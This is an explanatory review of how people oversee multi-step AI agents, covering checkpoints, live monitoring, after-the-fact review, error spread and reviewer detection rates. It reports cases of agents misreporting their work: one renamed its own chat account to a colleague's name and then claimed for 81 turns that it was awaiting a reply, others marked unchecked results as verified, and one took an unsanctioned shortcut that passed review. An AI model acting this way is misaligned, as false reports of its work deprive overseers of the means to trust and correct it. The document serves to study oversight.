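# Human Oversight of AI Agent Decisions by Individuals and by Teams

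## What it means for people to review an AI agent's decisions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

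An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code, using a website or sending a payment. Someone reviewing an agent may have to judge dozens of actions, some of which have already changed something in the world, rather than the single text of a chatbot's answer. Gaube and colleagues leave each organisation to decide whether its overseers work individually or in teams. A second reviewer costs about as much as the first, and it is unclear how many more errors the second one finds.

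### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop hands its refund requests to an agent. A customer writes that a jacket does not fit. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the return policy, works out the amount, sends the payment and emails the customer. Each action is a step. The whole sequence is a run, and the record of the run (searches, retrieved pages, commands, any explanation the model wrote) is the trace. A reviewer is a person who checks the steps or the result and can flag, stop or correct them.

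How much a reviewer has to consider depends on more than the AI model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system made up of a model, the software that gives it tools and permissions, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. The same model could recommend that an employee issue a refund, prepare the refund for approval, or pay it out directly.

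Now suppose the customer bought the same jacket twice, once for €120 and once on sale for €80, and wants to return the €80 one. During the order lookup, the agent opens the €120 order by mistake. That order qualifies for a refund, so the agent refunds €120 and sends a polite email. An error is a step that leaves the work in a wrong state, and here that step is the lookup. The four later steps handle the wrong order correctly. This run has one error if we count only the step that introduced the wrong state, but five if we also count the steps that relied on it, so an agent's error rate depends on which convention is used.

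*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, terms taken from the engineering of reliable computers. A fault is a possible cause (the agent took the first search result), an error is a deviation in state (it now works from the wrong order), and a failure is a departure from what the system was supposed to deliver (the shop overpays by €40). A reviewer who catches the error before the payment prevents the failure.

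The refund error is also a silent error, meaning that nothing visibly fails and the result looks right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants worked with an agent on tasks that contained a silent defect, a blatant one or none.

Several parties could catch the wrong order. The agent might notice the mismatch at a later step, or a second agent or a simple software rule might compare the amount with the customer's message. An employee might spot it, or the customer might report it, though customers have little reason to report a mistake that gains them €40. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives a rare count of who catches errors in real work, from three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several others. The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors and caught many of its own. The human caught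 errors introduced by others in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, compared with 18%, 25% and 22% for the lead agent. The human also introduced errors, and once said that no data existed yet when the files were already on disk. The percentages of corrections leave out errors that nobody noticed, so they cannot show how good anyone was at finding errors.

### Checkpoints, live monitoring and review after the run

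In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh sort oversight by when it happens. Steering happens before the run, when people set the agent's task, limits and permissions. Real-time monitoring happens during the run, and post-hoc auditing happens after it. They count mandatory approvals as part of real-time monitoring, but it helps to separate approvals from watching because the reviewer has different things to see and undo in each.

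At a checkpoint, the run stops until a person approves the next action. The shop might require approval for every payment above €100. The reviewer then sees the proposed refund, the order number and perhaps a short summary. No money has moved yet, so a refusal only causes a delay. The weakness of a checkpoint is that the reviewer sees only a small part of the run. The order number, the price and the policy check are consistent because they all derive from the same wrong order, so the reviewer can find the mismatch only by going back to what the customer wrote. Passi and Singh found that users cannot easily reconstruct the process behind an interim result that they must approve.

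Live monitoring means watching the agent's steps as they happen, with the power to interrupt. A reviewer could catch the wrong order as it opens, but interrupting does not undo finished steps, and some of them may be irreversible. Passi and Singh consider live monitoring exceptionally difficult because the reviewer faces as much material as an auditor and has to interpret it while the agent keeps working. They want interfaces to show a few informative cues instead of a scrolling log. A researcher in the biology laboratory they observed had such a cue for an analysis of walking fruit flies. A plot of the left and right leg tips should show two waves in opposite phase, and if it does not, something earlier went wrong. Even a good cue can miss errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video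 frame while the plot still looks plausible.

Someone who reviews a run after it ends can see the whole trace and the finished result, and the agent is no longer acting while they read. But the payment has already gone out, and the shop can only ask for the €40 back or write it off. The trace may also be too long to read with care. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to name the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

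Reviewers who check an agent's answer without reading its log can miss a flawed method. In a case from the same laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the output fell within the researchers' tolerance and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's procedure.

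Resetting an agent may not be enough to undo a run. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would leave the account renamed. The agent may also repeat its mistake after a reset. Among 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35, while in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would follow again. An AI model did the study's annotation, so these counts are approximate.

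Having a stop button is therefore little evidence that oversight is effective, a point Zhu and Cai also make about takeover controls. Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer knows what the system can and cannot do, can observe its actions, can control its behaviour, and can intervene in time. They think builders tend to provide for control and timely intervention but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

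### Counting what a reviewer finds

Take an invented case in which a shop employee reviews 1,000 steps, 40 of which contain an error.

| | Step contains an error | Step is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags the step | 28 | 48 | 76 |
| Reviewer lets it pass | 12 | 912 | 924 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of steps that contain an error (40 of 1,000, or 4%). The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer flags (28 of 40, or 70%), and the miss rate is the remaining 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that the reviewer flags (48 of 960, or 5%).

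Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches errors. This reviewer judges 940 of 1,000 steps correctly, but a colleague who flags nothing would judge 960 correctly. Because errors are rare, most of the reviewer's flags are also wrong (48 of 76), even though the reviewer rarely flags a correct step. If there were ten errors instead of forty, and the reviewer flagged errors and correct steps at the same rates as before, about seven in eight flags would be false alarms. The share of false alarms affects how long people keep taking flags seriously.

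A hit rate means little without its false-alarm rate, since a person who flags everything catches every error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to tell errors from correct work separately from their readiness to flag something. The standard measure of that ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the reviewer in the table, d′ = 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. Someone with a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 13% has almost the same d′, so by this measure the two reviewers tell errors from correct work about equally well, but the second flags more readily. The reviewing conditions also matter. In the two online experiments of *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*,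 both the information people received beforehand and the design of the display affected how well they caught errors in information that an AI system had extracted.

Research on older automation, such as cockpit systems, divides the mistakes of human monitors in another way. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. A commission error is following a machine's output although it is wrong. The employee makes an omission error if the refund agent raises no warning about the two jackets and the employee never looks. The employee makes a commission error if the agent displays "order verified, €120" and the employee approves it with the customer's message open in the next window. Both can come from automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The two errors are harder to tell apart with agents than with a cockpit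 alarm, because the same system does the work and reports on it, so a wrong "verified" is both a false statement and a missing warning.

### Alone, apart or together

Three arrangements of reviewers recur in the research. In the first, one reviewer checks the work alone. In the second, separate reviewers judge the same work without contact, and a rule combines their verdicts, such as "stop the payment if anyone objects" or "stop it if most object". In the third, an interacting team communicates before it gives a verdict. A division of labour differs from all three because several people oversee one system, but perhaps only one of them ever looks at a given step. Gaube and colleagues describe one in which an operator monitors single outputs, a domain expert takes borderline cases and a compliance officer watches the communication between operators and developers.

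Claims that a team "did better" need checking because they can refer to quite different comparisons. Suppose three employees separately review the same work, which contains 40 errors, and find 20, 24 and 28 of them. They then review comparable work together and find 30. The team has found more errors than its average member (24) and its best member (28). But if their separate lists together cover 34 different errors, combining those lists would catch more errors than the discussion did, though it would also include every false alarm that any of them raised.

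The fair comparison for a team depends on the organisation's alternative. A manager who would otherwise assign whoever is free should compare the team with its average member. The best member is a tougher standard and is hard to use in advance, since nobody may know who the best reviewer is until someone has counted the errors. Anyone who wants to know whether discussion helps should compare the team with the same people working separately, because this keeps the number of people constant. The hours may still differ, as meetings take time that a lone reviewer could use to reread the trace.

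No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to oversee a multi-step AI agent either alone or in a team. The evidence comes instead from probability theory and from studies of pairs who monitored older automation, groups that judged one-off AI recommendations, and individuals who reviewed agents, as in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026).

### How organisations check agents today

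Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed picture of current practice in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between July and October 2025, they collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and focused on the 86 systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams. Two of their figures bear directly on human review, and both need to be reported with their denominators.

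Sixty of the 86 survey respondents reported how many steps their deployed agent can run before needing user input. The limit was at most ten steps for 68% of these systems (about 41) and at most four for 47%. The input might be an approval, but it might also be a missing detail or the next request. For a small minority of systems, the "user" is other software.

The second figure is 74%, which Pan and colleagues describe as the share of agents that depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 respondents answered, so the figure represents 23 systems, and sampling error alone could shift it by about 15 percentage points either way. Respondents could select every method they used to gain confidence in the agent's output, so the result shows that 74% used human checks, but not that these were the main checks. The human category also included red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make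 a system fail, which is quite different from an employee reading a trace. About half of the systems (52%) used an AI model as a judge.

Neither percentage measures how many people look at each run or how many errors they find. The interviews give a better sense of the work. At one company, engineers carry out the actions that an agent recommends to keep the company's systems running. Other teams have an AI judge score each response, then send experts the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that sample, nobody would look at an error that the judge scored as safe.

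Usage data from one developer suggest that people rely less on checkpoints as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption does not necessarily mean the user caught an error, since 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The product has since moved in the same direction. According to InfoQ's *Inside Claude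 Code Auto Mode* (2026), a newer mode asks for human approval only at selected checkpoints for sensitive operations.

Human involvement is also less common in more complex work. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic cannot see any review that its customers carry out afterwards. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Pan and colleagues found that many builders avoid long runs. In their survey, deployed systems ran for fewer steps than prototypes and research systems. They attribute this difference to cost, delay and the way failures amplify as a run goes on.

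## How errors accumulate over an agent's run

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making an error at each step, and a single error spoils the result. The agent will complete a five-step refund correctly 90% of the time, but a 50-step job only 36% of the time. In general, if the chance of an error at each step is p, the chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − p)^n.

If a reviewer watches every step, catches a share c of the errors and repairs each at once, an error survives only when the agent makes it and the reviewer misses it. This has probability p(1 − c) at each step, so the chance of a run with no surviving error rises to (1 − p(1 − c))^n. If c is 60%, errors survive at 0.8% of steps, and the 50-step job ends with no surviving error 67% of the time. A second reviewer would raise c further, by an amount that depends on how often the two miss the same errors.

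With the reviewer, this agent can run for 86 steps before its chance of a clean run drops to one half, about 2.5 times the 34 steps it can run without one. A hit rate of c lengthens the run by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − c), so each additional percentage point adds more steps than the one before. Getting the 50-step job right nine times in ten would require a hit rate of about 90%.

This calculation can overstate how much the reviewer helps, because it assumes that the reviewer checks the fiftieth step as carefully as the first, repairs every error perfectly and loses nothing to false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a 50-step run would stop two or three times for no reason. The calculation can also understate the agent's reliability, because it assumes that the agent never notices and fixes its own mistakes. It also assumes that every step is equally risky and that an error at one step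 does not change the risk at the next. Wang and colleagues treat the formula only as a baseline, because recovery and dependence between steps can push the true figure well above or below it.

### Testing the constant rate against benchmark data

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied almost the same model to data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task an agent can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need fits the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

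An agent with a constant failure rate should reach 80% reliability on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For 99% reliability, the tasks would have to be about 1/70 as long as that horizon.

The measured ratio is usually below 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's early 2025 data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, for a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons one-sixth to one-quarter as long as 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25.

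Results for later models are mixed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves to two public releases of METR's data. In the older release, the curves imply a ratio of 0.27 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5, not far from Ord's prediction. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models have a ratio of 0.25 or less. Anyone deciding whether a person still needs to check the work needs horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%, but METR warns that it has too few tasks to measure these with confidence.

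In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number, k, for how the failure rate changes over a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. For every model k was below 1, with most near 0.6, and for humans it was about 0.37. A k of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at 0.15 of the 50% horizon. Ord concluded that the further an agent gets, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. He also called the 99% horizon deeply uncertain, because a rival curve that fits slightly better makes it 20 times longer.

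Zhao objects that METR's curve cannot show a falling failure rate within a task, because its short and long tasks are different tasks. In an invented example, an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and five hours on the rest. Its failure rate does not fall within any task. Yet its 50% horizon is 59 minutes and its 80% horizon is 13 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, because nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

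Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated runs in METR's data. In 83% of the sets, the agent either passed every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. In Zhao's own analysis of repeated runs, no model's failure rate clearly fell over the course of a task. For the five leading models in the older release, the rate seemed to rise, but in the newer release this apparent rise disappeared for tasks whose human time was measured rather than estimated.

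Zhao's conclusion is tentative. It holds only if, among other things, the first hour of an eight-hour task resembles a one-hour task, which METR's data cannot confirm. A rising rate could also mean that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. The paper is a preprint by one author, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Pass-or-fail results do not show whether an early error makes later ones more likely, so researchers would need to read the runs themselves to find out.

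### How one wrong fact spreads

Suppose the online shop asks its agent to reorder 240 jackets for the winter. At step 3, the agent opens an old price list and writes in its notes that a carton holds 12 jackets, but the supplier now packs 20. At step 9, the agent divides 240 by 12 and decides to order 20 cartons. At step 14, it books shelf space for 240 jackets. The supplier's quote arrives at step 18 and lists "20 cartons, 400 units", but the agent copies only the price. It places the order at step 21. At step 22, it checks the order against its notes, finds that 20 cartons of 12 make 240, and tells the manager that everything is correct, but the supplier delivers 400 jackets.

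As with the refund, almost every later step is consistent with the first mistake. Under the simple formula, a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching this error. In practice, the reviewer has two good chances to catch it, at the price list and at the quote, and the steps in between make the wrong number look better established.

Wang and colleagues studied this kind of spread in their 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. For each run, an AI model recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, where the resulting wrong state spread, and whether anything in the trace contradicted it. They distinguish seven dynamics, and one run can show several.

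| Dynamic | What happens | Failed runs (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The agent keeps a wrong state and uses it again | 74 |
| Observability debt | The trace lacks the links needed to find the cause | 44 |
| Repeated exposure | More steps give an error more chances to occur | 38 |
| Drift | The run moves away from its goal, plan or policy | 36 |
| Cascade | One error affects several later events | 23 |
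| Resource exhaustion | The run or its repair uses up the budget | 18 |
| External impact | Restoring the agent leaves effects elsewhere in place | 0 |

The formula describes only repeated exposure, and contamination was about twice as common. In the jacket run, the agent reuses the carton size, which is contamination, and the same number makes the order, the shelf booking and the message to the manager wrong, which is a cascade. The run would also count as external impact, because deleting the note does not cancel the order. The table lists zero cases of external impact because the test material was questions and programming tasks in closed environments.

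In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence, like the supplier's quote, that contradicted the error before the failure appeared. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on the contradiction. Usually an agent had it in its input and never mentioned it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on, as when a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the affected gyms as verified. At least in this sample, most failed runs therefore contained unused evidence that a reviewer could find.

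The annotating model also judged which safeguards could have caught each failure. It found that an independent judge who reads the neglected evidence could have caught 70 of the 95, and human review only 31. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place, so the counts are only the model's judgments based on the traces. The gap also depends on how one defines human review, because a person who reads the neglected evidence does the same thing as the independent judge.

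Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the wrong state. This result makes agents look worse at repairing errors than they are, because the sample contains only failures. Wang and colleagues traced each failure to a fault that survived to the end, which ruled out any fault an agent had fully repaired. In most of the 11 runs where human annotators had blamed an earlier step than the study did, the agents had later fixed that earlier error.

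There is more direct evidence that errors make later errors more likely. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who inserted wrong outputs into an AI model's history and found that its later accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues also cite results for a programming agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The experiment is better evidence, because hard tasks make both earlier and later edits more likely to fail, which could explain some of the drop in the programming agent's success rate.

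Wang and colleagues account for recovery by replacing the simple formula with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid failure over 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. The rates are invented, but they show why a reviewer who finds an error late can still save a run, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

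### Finding an error early or late

In the jacket run, correcting the carton size at step 3 means changing one number in the notes, but the error is hard to notice then because it is a small detail among many and has had no consequences yet. When the lorry arrives with 400 jackets, the problem is obvious, but somebody has to trace it back from the delivery through the order, the calculation and the notes to a price list that the agent read 18 steps before it ordered.

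Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the 88 runs where they could measure it. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. The longest gap was 126 steps. Wrong decisions and invented facts tended to surface sooner than misread observations, which took a median of 8.5 steps to surface. People looking for the cause can also choose too late a step. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in these runs, but Wang and colleagues placed the origin earlier in 37 of the 88, typically by three steps. The annotators had a slightly different task, which was to find the step whose correction would have saved the run, but the step they marked often only acted on a wrong assumption already in the plan.

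Some faults leave few visible signs at any stage. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, trained software to flag abnormal runs from features such as the number of steps and tools. It did well on runs that looped or produced error messages, but missed some short runs that took a wrong path and otherwise looked normal. A person who skims traces for odd lengths and repeated steps could plausibly miss the same runs.

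Errors need to be caught and repaired before the agent takes an irreversible action, which in the jackets example happens at step 21. A repair after that point can do damage of its own. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a test in which the confirmation of an action gets lost and the agent tries again. In 53% of trials, the agent carried out the action twice. A reviewer who tells an agent to redo a payment step needs to know whether the first payment went through.

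### Intervening live compared with diagnosing afterwards

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared overseers that intervene during a run with overseers that diagnose it afterwards. All the overseers were AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The agents under review were small AI models doing back-office work for a simulated online retailer, such as paying compensation for late deliveries or handling a product recall. Canale and Soulis selected 62 runs in which an agent failed and usually failed again on fresh attempts. The runs averaged 66 steps.

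In the diagnosis condition, the overseer reads the complete trace, knows that the run failed, and names one step and one replacement action. Software restores the simulated shop to that point, carries out the replacement, and lets the same agent continue on its own, five times. The score is the success rate of these continuations minus the success rate when the software replays the agent's original action from the same point. Without this subtraction, an overseer would get credit for luck, because 28% of continuations succeeded even when the software replayed the original action at a random step.

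In the live condition, the overseer follows the run as it unfolds, without knowing how it will end. At a checkpoint before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the overseer can let the action proceed or replace it, but can replace only one action per run. An average run had 17 checkpoints. Canale and Soulis also included 25 runs that were heading for success so they could count false alarms. Four models served as overseers in both conditions, and the table shows how many percentage points their interventions added to the success rate on the 62 failing runs.

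| Overseer | Diagnosis afterwards | Live intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did significantly worse live (p = 0.002). It intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 sound ones, so it could tell bad runs from good ones. Its weakness was the timing and content of its interventions. On average it stepped in 31% of the way through the run, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy. The agent then still had to make the decision and could repeat its mistake. The other overseers more often corrected the pending action itself. At least one model, then, caught failing runs reliably but made mediocre repairs, whereas the formula at the start of this section assumes that every catch is a perfect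 repair.

One run shows how much the choice of which step to change can matter. The agent took 44 steps to handle a late-delivery claim, but the required email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the run afterwards rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five out of five continuations then succeeded. Three models went back to step 34 and made the agent look at an order, after which one to three out of five succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and every continuation failed, although three out of five succeeded when the agent repeated its original action.

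The late repair did better here because the agent had few steps left to get wrong, but that does not make late repair the better policy. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. The simulation also makes late diagnosis look better than it would in practice, because the software can undo every refund and email that followed the chosen step, which a real shop cannot do.

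The study covers one simulated environment, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single agent model. Its estimates could be off by about ten points either way. It supports the narrow claim that how well an overseer explains failures does not reliably predict how well it prevents them. Whether human reviewers show the same gap is unknown.

### How people assign blame when the result comes late

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) provides some evidence on how people trace the cause of a failure that appears late. Participants played a game in which several AI systems contributed to the result. Each player commanded a fleet with five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send out in defence, and another recommended how many to send on the attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes.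 They could watch the battle and the running score, but they saw the final result only after a series of connected decisions. The analysis covers 26 players with six games each.

The timing of the defence mattered most, and the timing of the attack mattered less. Players scored higher when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. Parakh and Feigh then looked at what players changed from one game to the next.

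After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged. After a good game they tended to keep their timing, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players corrected the wrong part of the system and, in effect, blamed the wrong adviser. Very bad results also made players more cautious overall (p = 0.043), although the most cautious strategies did not score best.

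This reading goes somewhat beyond the data. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in strategy, but a player might hold back the attack to keep aircraft in reserve, without blaming the attack adviser. Some players did correct the defence. Those who had used the adviser's approach of sending defenders immediately and together changed strategy after bad games more often than the most defensive players did. The experiment also had no group given immediate feedback on each decision, so it cannot show how much of the misdirected correction came from the delay.

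The players also made the decisions themselves, with AI advice, while a reviewer checks decisions an agent has already made. If the result carries over, reviewers who learn of a failure only at the end may fix whatever is closest to the visible damage. After the jacket delivery, they would limit the size of orders but leave the old price list where the agent will find it again.

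## How well one reviewer finds an agent's errors

In experiments where the researchers knew which of an agent's results were wrong, people working alone caught 39% to 54% of the wrong results. The studies had 12 to 36 participants, who did short tasks in which errors were common. These figures are the closest thing to a baseline for judging what a second reviewer or a team adds.

### Checking a web agent's answers

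*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace describes every action in text, groups the actions under summaries and stores screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the shopping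 cart held only two items, but the participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three.

These counts describe the combined results of the person and the agent, so they don't show how often reviewers noticed errors. Some participants saw a flaw and accepted it. One received five of six relevant tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing, and decided that five was probably good enough.

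The second study comes closer to measuring a hit rate. Participants judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct, using one of three summaries, and could also see the full trace. One summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a text explaining the answer, with citations linking to screenshots. The third was a specification listing the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that a museum member would bring no guests.

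| Summary | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. That may be why the flowchart did worst, since it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how the agent carried out each one. The comparison is loose, however, because each summary came with its own tasks, and for some of them the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

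With all three summaries, people did better on correct answers (about 92% overall) than on wrong ones (about 52%). Jain and colleagues likewise report that people adopt correct AI suggestions more readily than they override wrong ones.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the original trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant passage and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unknown. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the standard trace for four and the new interface for the other four, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages the paper reports.

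| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, but only because people raised two fewer false alarms in 48 judgments. They caught 54% of the errors with either interface. With the new one, they caught errors about 40 seconds faster, although the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. They were also more confident in their judgments when they missed an error, and the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

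The new interface shortened the search for evidence, which explains the gain in speed. But the researchers wrote its annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reader saw a green check mark. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could check single facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have. Everyone could use a browser freely, and many people did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions.

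### Finding silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each asked a programming agent to write six short Python functions for a gym's software. Two functions were correct, two had a visible failure, and two had a silent defect, such as code that merged back-to-back classes into one booking. Each function had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it in, and the instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

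The visible failures made the checks fail, and a comment named the problem, so participants readily saw that something was wrong. The silent defects passed every check, and participants found and repaired 28 of 71 (39%). This figure is slightly stricter than a hit rate because it counts only defects that participants both found and repaired. It has no accompanying false-alarm rate.

The detection rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people found that the billing code ignored refunds, but only one of 12 found the merged classes. Average confidence was about the same on both tasks. A single detection rate for human reviewers therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors they faced.

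Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. They missed a silent defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that asks reviewers how sure they are and sends only the doubtful cases to a colleague would miss most of these errors.

Time was a better sign of whether people resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. On the tasks where they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), which fits with reading and thinking. Part of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so the figures do not show that a slower review would have caught more.

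Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness also gave some indication of whether they had caught a defect, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught.

Reviewers with more programming skill resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

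### The steps at which detection fails

To catch a silent error, a reviewer has to notice that the work needs scrutiny, choose a check that could expose the error, read the result correctly and act on it. *Looks Fine to Me* traced what each participant did on the silent-defect tasks, so each of the 43 misses can be assigned to one of these steps.

| Step that failed | What the participant did | Misses |
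|---|---|---|
| Noticing that scrutiny was needed | Relied on the mandatory checks alone | 6 |
| Choosing a check | Ran only generic checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Choosing a check | Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Reading the result | Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Acting on it | Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |

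Choosing the check accounts for 28 of the 43 misses. The boundary with noticing is blurred, because someone who asks the agent to "check the code" may suspect a problem or may only be going through the motions. But once participants had evidence that exposed the defect, they usually succeeded, resolving 26 of 35 such cases. (They resolved two more defects by other routes.)

The billing task shows why a generic check fails. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. To find the error, a reviewer had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero, or spot the mistake in the code.

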